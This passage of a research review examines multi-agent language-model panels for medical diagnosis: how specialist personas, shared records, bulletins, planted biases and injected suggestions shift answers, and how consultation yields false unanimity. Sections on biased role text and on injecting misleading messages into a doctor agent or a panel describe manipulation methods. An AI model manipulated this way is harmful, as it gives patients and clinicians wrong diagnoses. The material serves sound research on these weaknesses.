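Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, then compared pairs of answers, one from a medical role and one from a control, without knowing which was which. On questions that tested whether a model gives patients unsafe advice, they preferred the medical role in 77.5% of the judgements they made with at least 50% confidence. Their agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.43 based on only 16 answers. The researchers had also selected cases on which three language-model judges agreed, so ordinary cases might produce less agreement. When the clinicians compared the reasoning behind triage decisions, they reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses, and the researchers could not compute a kappa.

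The experiment shows that a title can change a model's answers a great deal. It included no neurologist, pulmonologist or general practitioner, so it cannot show whether two specialists would disagree.

### Titles that match the disease

The title "cardiologist" points to an organ, whereas an emergency title doesn't. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) tested titles like "cardiologist" on ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each model read real hospital discharge summaries and had to place each main diagnosis in one of 17 disease groups, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. The researchers presented every summary under six conditions: the specialty that matched the true diagnosis, a mismatched specialty, a randomly drawn clinical specialty, a generalist, a non-clinical role, and no role.

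The matching specialty raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points over no role, depending on the model. The mismatched specialty left it almost unchanged.

Some of that gain must come from the title acting as a hint, because the researchers chose it based on the correct diagnosis. In a real panel, the coordinator picks the specialists after reading the case, so their titles can only reflect its own guess about the diagnosis.

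The result for mismatched titles is more relevant to agreement. If a model playing a dermatologist still classifies a heart attack as circulatory disease, then personas of different specialties on one model should mostly reach the same broad diagnosis, because the record outweighs the title. Measurements inside the models support this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues located a direction in each model's internal activations that separates notes about one disease group from all the others. The matching title moved the model further along the correct direction, but a randomly drawn specialty did not. The 17 groups are coarse, though, and a title could still affect finer choices, such as which organism caused a pneumonia.

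A matching title did not reliably make longer answers better either. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about muscles, bones and joints under different roles, and two raters, a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student, compared the answers. They preferred answers written with no role to those from the matching specialist by 41 judgements to 23, with the rest tied. They preferred the matching specialist to a mismatched one, but only by 36 to 24.

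### One child and four specialists

Specialist titles should matter most where real specialties disagree about the same patient. Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose such a case for *Ask WhAI*. Their simulated patient is a 7-year-old girl who suddenly develops severe obsessive behaviour, separation anxiety and changes in her handwriting soon after an infection. Her symptoms fit PANDAS, a condition in which a streptococcal infection is thought to trigger an immune response that disturbs the brain. Medical specialties have argued for decades about whether infections cause such symptoms.

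In this simulation, the girl sees the specialists one at a time, with no group discussion, and an agent playing her parent talks to each of them. Each specialist writes a note in a shared medical record that later specialists can read. A laboratory agent holds the test results and releases each one only if a specialist has ordered that test. After every visit, the software asks the specialist what it believes about the cause and keeps the exchange out of the record so that it doesn't influence anyone else. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

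After a first visit, with the same initial record in front of them, the four personas took these positions on whether an infection could have triggered the illness:

| Persona | Opening position | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatric neurologist | Sceptical | Infections are too common to show a cause. Would want a specific antibody that affects nerve cells, or a well-controlled trial |
| Paediatric rheumatologist | Finds it plausible | Similar inflammatory illnesses follow other infections, and doctors often treat rare childhood diseases without randomised trials |
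| Child psychiatrist | Treats it as sudden obsessive-compulsive disorder or anxiety of unknown cause | Standard treatment applies unless evidence shows a biologically distinct illness |
| General paediatrician | Defers to specialists | Follows professional guidelines and refers unusual cases |

These personas disagree more about what would count as proof than about the child. The neurologist and the rheumatologist both acknowledge that no specific antibody has been found, but only the neurologist treats this as a reason for doubt. In the proceedings version, *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an immunologist replaces the rheumatologist in the list of opening positions. The immunologist accepts the same comparison with other illnesses that follow infections, but relies on markers of an immune attack on nerve cells.

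The roles also affected which evidence the agents collected. When the researchers asked the psychiatrist persona why nobody had ordered a strep test, it replied, "Because we don't do strep tests. That is done by a pediatrician." The paediatrician persona argued that guidelines advise against the test in a child with no current sore throat. The laboratory agent releases results only for tests that a specialist orders, so the personas could all keep to their roles and still leave the group without a strep result.

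The researchers attribute these positions to assumptions that the model learned in training and that the role prompt brings out. Their prompts also supply some of the assumptions directly. The paediatrician's prompt describes the persona as cautious about overdiagnosis, states that official guidance does not endorse PANDAS as a proven diagnosis, and lists a study that "reinforces your caution". The documentation also gives "skeptical neurologist" as an example of a persona file. Moore and colleagues began the project after the bare instruction "You are a pediatric neurologist" made ChatGPT argue with surprising rigidity, so a title alone may have some effect. But it is unclear from the opening positions in the table how much of the disagreement came from the title and how much from the extra text.

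### What moved the four specialists

Moore and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. In one experiment they gave every agent a bulletin which stated that the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) had recognised infection-triggered syndromes of this kind as a research focus. In others they changed only the wording of the private question. The proceedings version gives the paediatrician's replies at five points in a series of visits:

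| Visit | Standard question: does it believe in an infectious cause? | Standard question, after the AAP bulletin | List ten diagnoses and pick the likeliest | Name the likeliest diagnosis, then state a belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sceptical | Sceptical | Viral sore throat | Sceptical |
| 2 | Sceptical | Sceptical | PANS | Sceptical |
| 3 | Sceptical | Neutral | PANS | Sceptical |
| 10 | Sceptical | Neutral | PANDAS | Sceptical |
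| 15 | Neutral | Believes | PANDAS | Believes |

PANS is a broader label for sudden psychiatric symptoms in children, and infection is only one of its possible triggers.

The bulletin moved the paediatrician from sceptical to neutral by the third visit and to belief by the fifteenth. It also softened the other personas, except the neurologist, whose position did not change. Because every agent received the bulletin, it pushed most of the group towards the same answer at once. Anyone who saw only the final positions might have thought several specialists had reached the same conclusion independently.

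The wording of the question had an effect even earlier. When asked to list diagnoses at the second visit, the paediatrician persona included PANS, though it still called itself sceptical when asked about an infectious cause. Moore and colleagues conclude that the request for a list of diagnoses made the model drop its cautious character. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, because a doctor can consistently diagnose PANS while doubting that an infection caused it. That explanation no longer works by the tenth visit, when the persona listed PANDAS, whose definition includes the streptococcal infection, but remained sceptical when asked about an infectious cause. A panel that asks its personas for an opinion on a theory may therefore record a disagreement that would disappear if it asked for a diagnosis.

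To test the effect of visit order, the researchers ran all six possible orders of the neurologist, psychiatrist and rheumatologist, three times each. Every run had 16 visits. The paediatrician saw the child at the start, between specialists and at the end. Its belief in an infectious cause, scored from 0 to 10, rose over the visits. An early visit to the rheumatologist raised the score most, and an early visit to the neurologist raised it least. After two of the three specialists had seen the child, the score was lower if the rheumatologist was the one remaining.

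The order affected the specialists as well. The rheumatologist was more convinced after the neurologist had seen the child than after the psychiatrist had, even though the neurologist was the sceptic. Moore and colleagues suggest that the neurologist's framing strengthened the effect. The available medical test results may also explain it, because a specialist could see results only from tests that someone had already ordered. Changing the order of visits therefore changed the evidence as well as the opinions in the record. The statistical tests use three runs per order, which show how much GPT-4o varies on this one child but not whether the results would hold for other patients.

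Early notes in the shared record strongly influenced later specialists, even when later evidence contradicted those notes, and hiding the notes weakened the effect. Agents changed their minds most reliably when the parent agent, or an instruction in the record, pointed out a contradiction and required them to respond. In one conversation, the parent agent kept asking why nobody would test for strep when the child had had a sore throat a few weeks before the symptoms. The paediatrician never openly changed its position but conceded that it wasn't dismissing the idea.

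Two assumptions were especially hard to change. The neurologist persona kept citing a 2008 study by Kurlan, Johnson and Kaplan to refute the infection theory, although according to Moore and colleagues the study does not support that claim. All the personas also assumed that the child must have a current strep infection, even though illnesses such as Sydenham chorea, a movement disorder that follows strep, can appear after the infection has gone. Documents, altered evidence and new prompts had little effect on these assumptions, except for a simulated AAP article stating that an infection can trigger sudden psychiatric symptoms.

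The researchers interpret this as a response to authority, with the agents weighing who made a claim as well as its content. That is plausible, particularly for a paediatrician agent whose prompt tells it to follow AAP guidance. But the article also stated the disputed conclusion outright, and the researchers describe no run in which the same text appeared under a less respected name, so the effect of the source cannot be separated from the effect of the direct claim. The article, which the researchers had made up, contained no new evidence about the girl.

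These results all come from one synthetic child and one model that was already old by late 2026. The child has a diagnosis that real specialists dispute, so the personas are more likely to disagree than they would be about a routine infection.

### Planting a bias or a hint in one agent

If a short role description can shift a model's judgement, a biased one might worsen a diagnosis that other agents are supposed to check. Hassan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Modeling Cognitive and Implicit Biases in Multi-Agent Medical Systems for Clinical Diagnoses* by writing biases into the role of a doctor agent. They used 22 reasoning biases, such as overconfidence, and 11 prejudices about patients, such as distrust because of their race or weight. The doctor, played by GPT-4.1, questions a patient agent, requests tests and can then consult a specialist agent for up to five turns. They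 ran 25 cases per bias on each of two case collections, one built from medical exam questions (MedQA) and the other from image quizzes in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, without the images.

Every planted bias lowered the doctor's accuracy. The doctor was right in 80% of the exam cases without a bias, 48% with an instruction that made it settle on a diagnosis too early, and 56% with one that made it overconfident. The median loss was 12 percentage points. In one transcript, an overconfident doctor hears that a patient's muscle weakness improves after rest, decides that this suggests myasthenia gravis, a disease of the connection between nerve and muscle, and proceeds on that assumption. Letting the doctor consult a specialist whose prompt contained no bias did not make up for the losses.

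These figures deserve some caution because there were only 25 cases. Each case is worth four percentage points, so the median loss is three cases. Some of the planted text also comes close to ordering the doctor to fail. For example, the instruction meant to induce a premature diagnosis said the doctor had quickly determined that the patient had cancer and had stopped considering other possibilities.

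The 80% baseline also looks high compared with a later study by some of the same researchers. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar system, also with GPT-4.1, on all 214 exam cases and found 58% accuracy with no interference. In Hassan and colleagues' tests, the doctor scored above 58% under 20 of the 22 reasoning biases. Their 25 cases may have been easier than average, and the gap shows how much a result can depend on which cases the researchers pick.

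Liu and colleagues planted suggestions instead of biases in the doctor's role. An extra agent, which had the correct diagnosis, told the doctor to consider a particular medical field and a group of diseases within it. To send these messages when the doctor's diagnosis was least settled, the researchers had it state its best diagnosis after each turn. They sent the suggestion at the turns where the new diagnosis differed most in meaning from the previous one.

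Correct suggestions raised accuracy from 50% to 56%, or to 60% when they came with reasons. Wrong ones lowered it to 48%, with or without reasons. Correct suggestions therefore changed accuracy more than wrong ones in this test, although Liu and colleagues call the system equally sensitive to both. Wrong suggestions did more harm in a set of 25 cases that were unstable both while the doctor questioned the patient and while it talked to the specialist. In those cases, a wrong suggestion during the questioning cut accuracy from 60% to 32%.

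The largest set of runs covered 1,061 scenarios and gave any suggestion at a fixed point, after the doctor had finished with the patient and before it consulted the specialist. Accuracy was 25.4% with no suggestion, 30.2% with a correct suggestion and its reasons, and 29.7% with a wrong suggestion and its reasons. Whether the suggestion was correct therefore made hardly any difference when its timing was not chosen to coincide with the doctor wavering.

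One of the study's baselines looks like a mistake. Liu and colleagues report a baseline accuracy of 19.0% on 25 cases for the test in which the doctor received up to three suggestions. No whole number of correct answers out of 25 gives 19.0%, but 4 out of 21 does, and another of their tests has the same baseline and covers 21 cases. If the figure belongs to that other test, the comparison in the three-suggestion test is invalid, and the error would explain why even wrong suggestions appear to double the doctor's accuracy in that test. The headline improvement of up to 40% seems to depend on this baseline.

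The transcripts make it clearer when the doctor takes advice seriously. In one, the patient is confused, feverish and stiff, and a planted message proposes viral encephalitis, an infection of the brain. The doctor calls this an important consideration, but then weighs the patient's long use of the antipsychotic haloperidol and returns to neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to such drugs. In another, the patient has a rectal mass with daily bleeding, and the doctor ignores three successive suggestions to consider diabetes. In these two cases, the doctor considered advice only when it was plausible, which is how a panel ought to work.

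Comparing the two studies suggests that a bias does more harm in the doctor's own role than in another agent's advice. Liu and colleagues had the outside agent build nine of Hassan and colleagues' bias descriptions, word for word, into its wrong suggestions. The loss from overconfidence was 24 points when it was part of the doctor's role and 6 when it came from the outside agent. For the bias towards settling too early, the loss fell from 32 points to 2. The cases and baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model may well follow text about who it is more closely than advice from another agent. If so, a badly written persona would be a greater danger to a panel than an agent that gives bad advice.

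Neither study can show how an error would spread around a panel, because the doctor consults at most one specialist and makes the final diagnosis itself. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) describes a method that could. The researchers replace one agent's message in a chosen round with a biased one. All the agents, including that one, then respond normally, and the researchers measure whether later decisions move towards the planted content. Because they write the planted message in advance, it stays the same whichever model they test and however the agents are connected. Their example is a hiring decision, but in a diagnostic panel the same method would show whether a microbiologist's confident mistake changes the pulmonologist's answer, and how many rounds later.

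### Three specialists, three organisms

In *Towards Next-Generation Medical Agent*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran the MedAgents protocol with GPT-4 and with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and printed several complete runs. One of them resembles the invented pneumonia panel of the previous section. It deals with the same stroke patient, but the question has a fifth option, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

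The specialists in MedAgents write their analyses before they see the answer options, so they could name any organism. The joint report then proposed *Staphylococcus aureus*, and the panel voted on it.

| Persona | Organism it considered most likely | Among the five options? | Vote on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Anaerobic bacteria from the mouth | No | Yes |
| Pulmonology | Anaerobic bacteria from the mouth | No | Yes |
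| Radiology | Anaerobic bacteria from the mouth | No | Yes |
| Neurology | *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | Yes |
| Microbiology | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | Yes | Yes |

The pulmonology, neurology and microbiology personas named three different causes. Before the report, only 3 of the 10 pairs of specialists agreed. Afterwards, all five approved an organism that none had put first, and it matched the answer Huang and colleagues give for their four-option version of the question.

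The report reached its answer largely by elimination. It noted that anaerobes, which are commonly suspected after aspiration, were not on the list. It set aside *Pseudomonas*, which was on the list, as more typical of patients on ventilators or with severely weakened immunity. The microbiology persona had argued the opposite, that *Pseudomonas* often infects debilitated patients after a long hospital stay. It still voted yes, probably with no record of that argument in its prompt. Five yes votes in this protocol show only that no persona objected to the report, not that five specialists agreed on the organism. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* includes this among its types of failure, in which a system merges the agents' conclusions and overlooks that they named mutually exclusive causes.

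A second run of the same question casts doubt on whether the specialist titles caused the split. This time the panel had a haematologist, a specialist in blood diseases, in place of the microbiologist. The neurology persona, which had chosen *Klebsiella* in the first run, leaned towards *Staphylococcus aureus*. The other four listed the same four hospital bacteria without choosing among them, and all five analyses began with almost the same sentence. The report named both *Pseudomonas* and *Staphylococcus aureus* as the most plausible causes, and every persona approved it.

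Xu and colleagues do not say which model produced each of these two runs, so the change could come from the model, the other specialists on the panel or chance. Separating a specialist title's effect from ordinary variation would take many runs with the same title on the same record.

The second run also contains an unnoticed disagreement. The patient's white blood cell count was 8,900 per cubic millimetre, which is normal, and several personas said so. The haematology persona described the count as slightly elevated, then voted for a report that called it normal.

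In another printed run, with GPT-4 playing every agent, the specialists initially agreed, but their joint report contradicted them. The patient is a 30-year-old woman who develops a cough and fever about a week after hiking in Mississippi. All five personas diagnosed histoplasmosis, an infection with the soil fungus *Histoplasma*, which is common in that region. The joint report instead named a different fungus, *Aspergillus*, citing branching filaments in the laboratory sample as typical of it. Four of the five personas approved the report, including the pathologist and the infectious disease specialist, and only the microbiologist voted against it. Two objected in the next round of voting, but the panel's answer was still wrong. When Xu and colleagues ran the case with o1, all five personas again diagnosed histoplasmosis, the report kept that diagnosis, and the panel answered correctly.

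## Experiments that record votes before and after consultation

The stroke patient's panel ended with five yes votes for an organism that none of its members had put first. To measure how often consultation produces that kind of agreement, researchers need every agent's answer before and after consultation on many questions with known answers, not just one printed run. Nguyen Van and colleagues collected such votes in November 2026, using their three-specialist version of the MedAgents protocol.

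They ran it on three open models, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. In the main runs, one model played all three specialists and the coordinator. The models answered 1,272 English questions from MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 2,000 questions drawn at random from VM14K, a Vietnamese set. Each question had four options. They ran each combination two or three times and averaged the results.

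### More agreement, less information

In the table, the figure before each arrow comes from the initial votes and the figure after it from the final votes. The AUROC rows measure how well disagreement among the three votes identifies the questions the panel gets wrong.

| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: panel unanimous | 81% → 97% | 90% → 96% | 56% → 84% |
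| English: unanimous answer right | 90% → 85% | 94% → 92% | 80% → 71% |
| English: unanimous and wrong, share of all questions | 8% → 15% | 5% → 8% | 11% → 24% |
| English: AUROC | 69 → 54 | 68 → 57 | 67 → 57 |
| Vietnamese: panel unanimous | 72% → 95% | 79% → 91% | 41% → 65% |
| Vietnamese: unanimous answer right | 80% → 73% | 76% → 72% | 64% → 54% |
| Vietnamese: unanimous and wrong, share of all questions | 15% → 26% | 19% → 26% | 15% → 30% |
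| Vietnamese: AUROC | 65 → 54 | 63 → 55 | 62 → 56 |

In all six combinations, consultation made the panels unanimous more often, but a unanimous answer became less likely to be right. Overall accuracy after consultation was always within 1.2 points of the accuracy of a plain majority of the initial votes.

The loss of disagreement during consultation matters most to a hospital that wants the panel to handle the easy cases alone. Suppose the hospital lets the Qwen panel answer 80% of the English questions and sends the rest to a doctor. If it chose the panel's questions at random, 16.7% of the panel's answers would be wrong. Choosing the questions with the most agreement among the final votes lowers that to 15.5%, and using the initial votes instead lowers it to 10.2%. Only about 3% of questions still show any disagreement after consultation, so the final votes give the hospital no basis for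 choosing most of the 20% it sends to a doctor.

Nguyen Van and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two larger models on all 11,094 four-option questions in the Vietnamese set. Unanimous errors became more common in each of the 30 specialties with at least 150 questions. On some questions, nearly every model and method chose the same option instead of the one in the answer key, suggesting that the key was wrong. Leaving out these questions did not change the direction of any result.

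### Where the new unanimity came from

The Qwen panel ended unanimous on about 97 out of 100 English questions. It had started unanimous on 81 of them and reached agreement during consultation on the other 16. The final answer was right on 90% of the questions that started unanimous, but on only 59% of those that started with a two-to-one split. A unanimous final vote does not show whether the panel agreed before consultation.

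In every model, panels that ended unanimous were right more often if they had started unanimous than if they had started split two to one. On the English set, accuracy was 81–94% for panels that started unanimous and 58–63% for those that started split. On the Vietnamese set, it was 67–80% and 42–51%, respectively.

Unanimous votes after consultation were also less stable than unanimous initial votes. When the researchers ran a question again with a different random seed, panels that had ended unanimous changed their answer in 2.5–18.6% of cases on the English set and 6.0–28.1% on the Vietnamese set. For panels with unanimous initial votes, the majority initial vote changed in only 0.7–7.1% and 2.4–13.2% of cases, respectively. Part of this gap comes from harder questions that joined the unanimous group during consultation, so it does not show that consultation made answers less stable where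 the panel already agreed. The re-run figures of 12.4% and 7.5% in the first section also describe panels that had ended unanimous.

### Who gave way

When the initial votes split two to one, the dissenter usually adopted the majority's answer. The table gives the share of dissenters who did so.

| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, dissenter was right | 72% | 62% | 59% |
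| English, dissenter was wrong | 76% | 68% | 78% |
| Vietnamese, dissenter was right | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Vietnamese, dissenter was wrong | 76% | 67% | 63% |

In every combination, dissenters who were wrong gave up their answers more often than dissenters who were right, so the evidence had some effect. But the difference was only 3 to 19 percentage points, and most dissenters who were right gave up their answers too. When exactly one specialist had the correct answer before consultation, the panel's final answer was wrong in 65–78% of cases. In one log from *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, only the radiology agent noticed enlarged ventricles on a brain scan, and the coordinator sided with the two agents that had called them normal.

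Consultation is supposed to settle these split questions. At least one specialist had the right answer on 69–93% of them, yet the final answer ranged from 3.5 percentage points less accurate to 1.6 points more accurate than the initial majority. Self-consistency, which here meant asking the model five times without roles and taking the most common answer, did better. On the questions that split the Qwen panel in English, it was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the panel.

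*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports the same tendency to follow the initial majority in general debates among three agents. When a group started two to one and ended unanimous, it chose the initial majority's answer on 73–83% of questions, depending on the model.

### Convergence alone does not destroy the signal

Votes after consultation are a poor guide to which answers are doubtful. Using a simulation, Nguyen Van and colleagues found that this is caused by which dissenters change their votes, not by the near-unanimity itself.

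An example with round numbers, close to the Qwen panel's English results, shows how. Of 100 questions, 80 start with a unanimous vote, and 72 of those answers are right. The other 20 start with a two-to-one vote. The majority is right on 12 of them, the dissenter on 5, and nobody on 3. The example compares two rules for how dissenters respond to the report. Under the indifferent rule, three in four dissenters switch to the majority's answer, whether they are right or wrong. Under the selective rule, every wrong dissenter switches and every right one keeps its answer.

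| | Unanimous, right | Unanimous, wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial votes | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 68 |
| Indifferent rule | 81 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Selective rule | 84 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 66 |

Both rules produce unanimous answers to 95 of the 100 questions. Under the selective rule, the majority is wrong on all five questions that remain split, so a split is a very good reason to consult a doctor. Under the indifferent rule, the five remaining splits are a random sample of the original 20, and 14 of the unanimous answers are wrong.

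The researchers did the same in a simulation with their recorded votes. They kept every vote except the dissenters' second votes, which they generated 200 times for each run under each rule. Under the indifferent rule, all dissenters gave way at one pooled rate, and the AUROC was 54–57 across the six combinations, about the same as for the real panels. Under the selective rule, only wrong dissenters gave way, and the AUROC was 61–68 at the same level of unanimity. No real panel could follow the selective rule, because its agents would need the answer key. The researchers included it to show that 95% unanimity and a useful warning signal can coexist. The indifferent rule is close to the assumption in Choi and colleagues' theory that agents only count answers.

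### Would the dissenters have moved anyway?

Nguyen Van and colleagues did not include a comparison in which specialists voted again without seeing the report. They asked each specialist whether it would "maintain or update" its answer, and language models often change an answer simply because someone asks again.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents change their answers when asked to reconsider alone, and then after seeing their peers' answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. On the questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed when the researchers asked an agent to reconsider without showing it any other agent's work. Of the answers that didn't change, 29% switched to a peer's answer after the agent saw its peers' choices. The rate of change without peer input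 was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

Studies differ on how much of the convergence comes from the second look alone. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether computer programs were correct. After one round of reading each other's verdicts and reasons, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one point. When the models took a second look without seeing their peers' responses, unanimity rose about 80% as much. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, 94–99% of the groups that started divided were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% of groups whose agents only reflected on their own answers. The type of question may explain some of the difference, since Shu's judges chose between two verdicts and any judge that changed its mind had to adopt the other one. Shu also had to drop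 many of the most contested programs because some judges' replies were unreadable, so the 95.2% describes the easier programs.

Another of Shu's conditions suggests that the peers' influence often had little to do with their arguments. When the judges saw random verdicts with stock justifications in place of their peers' real ones, 89.5% of their subsequent changes went towards the random majority.

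The final votes are still not a useful warning signal. In Shu's panel, the specialists had earlier disagreed on two-thirds of the wrong decisions, but by the third round every remaining wrong decision was unanimous. A second vote could in principle be better informed if the specialists changed their votes because they reread the question, but it would not restore that warning.

### Evidence that peers can help

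Other results show agents learning from one another. In Hao and colleagues' tests, an agent with a wrong answer and at least one correct peer adopted the right answer about 40% of the time after reading its peers' reasoning, while an agent with a right answer adopted a wrong one about 32% of the time. The agents compared had equal numbers of peers on their side, so the difference doesn't come only from how many peers agreed with them.

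But the group gained nothing from this. About half of the agents that held firmly to a wrong answer had no correct peer to learn from. A majority vote after the agents read their peers' full reasoning was right on 77.35% of the questions, the same as a majority vote after each agent reconsidered alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) also found no group benefit, using ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B on hard exam subjects. Agents that read their peers' reasoning fixed 19% of their wrong answers but lost 13% of their right ones. The team's vote was right on 61% of questions, against 67% when the ten agents revised their work in isolation.

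The clearest gain on medical questions comes from *Collaborative intelligence in AI* (2025), in which several instances of one language model answered 325 questions from the US licensing exam and discussed the ones on which they differed. The majority answer was right on 298 questions before discussion, and the consensus was right on 308 afterward. This net gain of ten is larger in proportion than any Nguyen Van and colleagues saw. Because the comparison is with the initial vote, some of the gain might have come from a second attempt alone. Discussion also could not fix the seven questions on which every instance started with the same wrong answer.

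### What a correct minority needs

A minority can win only if its members speak up and the others can still change their minds. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, turned this into a threshold. Their mathematical model has two possible answers and three rates:

- *c*, the withholding rate, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
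- *a* is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- *γ* is how much more often agents who face dissent move to the right answer than away from it.

If nearly everyone is wrong, the share of agents who privately hold the right answer is multiplied in each round by about

1 − *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *γ*

The correct minority grows when this number exceeds 1, which happens when *c* is below *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*). With *a* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.6, the threshold is 0.55. The minority grows by 27% per round if agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, but if they withhold it 70% of the time, it shrinks by 17% per round and the group stays wrong.

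To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues recorded what each agent said in the discussion, then asked it the same question in a separate call, telling it that nobody would see the answer. They call this second answer private but do not claim it is what the model believes. In August and September 2026, they tested nine models on four sets of problems in which each agent held different clues. Withholding was most common on MedEInst, a set of medical diagnosis cases. Most of the private clues there were neutral, and even the decisive one was weak compared with the shared case description. Discussion improved accuracy only slightly on this set, and the improvement was smaller the further the withholding rate exceeded the threshold.

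The model assumes a large group, so its threshold doesn't apply exactly to a panel of three. It still gives a reason to expect trouble in typical specialist panels, because their agents all read the same case and a dissenter seldom has a fact that the majority lacks.

Models that reason before answering stated their disagreement more often than older models, but they also privately switched to the majority's answer more often. They tended to share only the evidence that supported their own choice.

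### Three different models, and full analyses in place of a report

Nguyen Van and colleagues tested two changes that might have protected the panel, both on the 2,000 Vietnamese questions.

Before consultation, the mixed panel, which had a different model in each role, gave more reliable unanimous answers than three copies of Qwen (see the section on measuring agreement). One consultation removed most of that advantage. The mixed panel was unanimous on 78.9% of questions, up from 39.6%, but its AUROC fell from 68 to 57 and the accuracy of its unanimous answers fell from 86.3% to 73.5%, close to the 72.7% for three copies of Qwen after consultation.

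Most of the new agreement came from the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy of its votes rose from 47.5% to 63.1% as it came to agree with the stronger models, whose accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. But its vote had been useful as a partly independent check, and it no longer serves that purpose when it copies the other models' answers.

The other variant replaced the coordinator's short report with the complete analyses of all three specialists, so that no argument was lost in a summary. Consultation still raised unanimity by about 20 points, to 92.7% of questions, and cut the AUROC from 63 to 55. Dissenters who were right abandoned their answer in about two-thirds of cases. Unanimous errors were about two points lower than with the short report, but this variant used nearly three times as many tokens as self-consistency.

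### Remedies that use votes the panel already has

The most direct remedy is to record the initial votes and use them to decide whether to defer. Nguyen Van and colleagues compared these votes with other signals a system could use to predict whether the panel's final answer is wrong. These ranges cover the three models on the English questions, except that the two-model signal comes from a single pair, scored against the two larger models' panels.

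| Signal | Model calls | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five answers from one model, no roles | 5 | 70–77 |
| Agreement among three answers from one model, no roles | 3 | 67–71 |
| Agreement among the three specialists' initial votes | 4 | 67–69 |
| Whether two different models give the same quick answer | 2 | 63–70 |
| Whether any specialist changed its vote | 9 | 64–67 |
| Agreement among the specialists' final votes | 9 | 54–57 |
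| The model's own grade of the question's complexity | 1 | 48–53 |

The specialists' initial votes were about as informative as three answers from the same model without any roles. MDAgents uses a complexity grade to decide whether a case gets a panel at all, but the bottom row shows that on these questions the grade barely predicted where the panel would go wrong.

A system can also stop early, returning the shared answer if the three initial votes match and consulting only if they differ. This came within 0.4 points of the full protocol's accuracy in all six combinations and needed 4.5 to 7.0 model calls per question instead of nine. With early stopping, using the initial votes to decide when to defer gave an AUROC of 62–70.

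The third option is to consult specialists only when plain samples disagree. The system asks one model five times, accepts the answer if at least four samples match, and convenes the specialists otherwise. On the English set, 5–29% of questions reached the panel, and accuracy was 1.2 to 4.2 points higher than when the panel was consulted on every question. But it was no higher than with self-consistency, which takes the most common of the five samples and uses no panel. Consultation improved on self-consistency in only one of the six combinations, Llama-3.1-8B on the Vietnamese questions, where it gained 2.0 points. These results are good evidence for limiting consultation to the questions that need it, but only weak evidence that specialists are useful.

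Nguyen Van and colleagues tested only one round of consultation, on multiple-choice exam questions that no clinician reviewed, using compressed models of 8 to 70 billion parameters with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. Models with better judgement might hold out more often when they are right to dissent. Stronger models still converge, though. In *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, panels of GPT-5 agents assessing aortic surgery patients failed to reach consensus in only 2 of 230 cases. That figure doesn't show whether the dissenters who gave way were right.

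### Unanimous from the first vote, and wrong

Initial votes give no sign of an error when they are all for the same wrong answer. This happened in Nguyen Van and colleagues' panels on 5–11% of the English questions and 15–19% of the Vietnamese ones. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for a way to catch these errors.

The system asks one model the same question eight times, each time as the same "medical assistant" rather than as different specialists. If the answers differ, it searches medical texts for the points in dispute and asks again, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds. The main model was Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, all eight answers matched in the first round on 746 questions, 59% of the total, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Unanimous first-round answers were wrong 18% of the time on the medical part of a harder general exam, 22% on an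 Indian medical entrance exam set, and 79% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions.

Agreement at the end of the process had an AUROC of 51 on MedQA, largely because a system that stops at unanimity gives nearly every question the same final score. The number of rounds needed to reach agreement was more informative. Answers that were unanimous in the first round were wrong 13.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for answers that became unanimous in the fourth.

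One of the 100 errors is the stroke patient with pneumonia. All eight samples chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, and none of their explanations took account of the week he had spent in hospital. Wang and colleagues then challenged the answer with what they call a counter-evidence probe. The model, prompted as a sceptical expert, writes two to four search queries meant to undermine the consensus. The system retrieves up to eight documents, shows them to the model and asks the question eight more times, telling it to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. For the stroke patient, one query concerned the usual causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia after a stroke. All eight new answers were *Staphylococcus aureus*, the reference answer.

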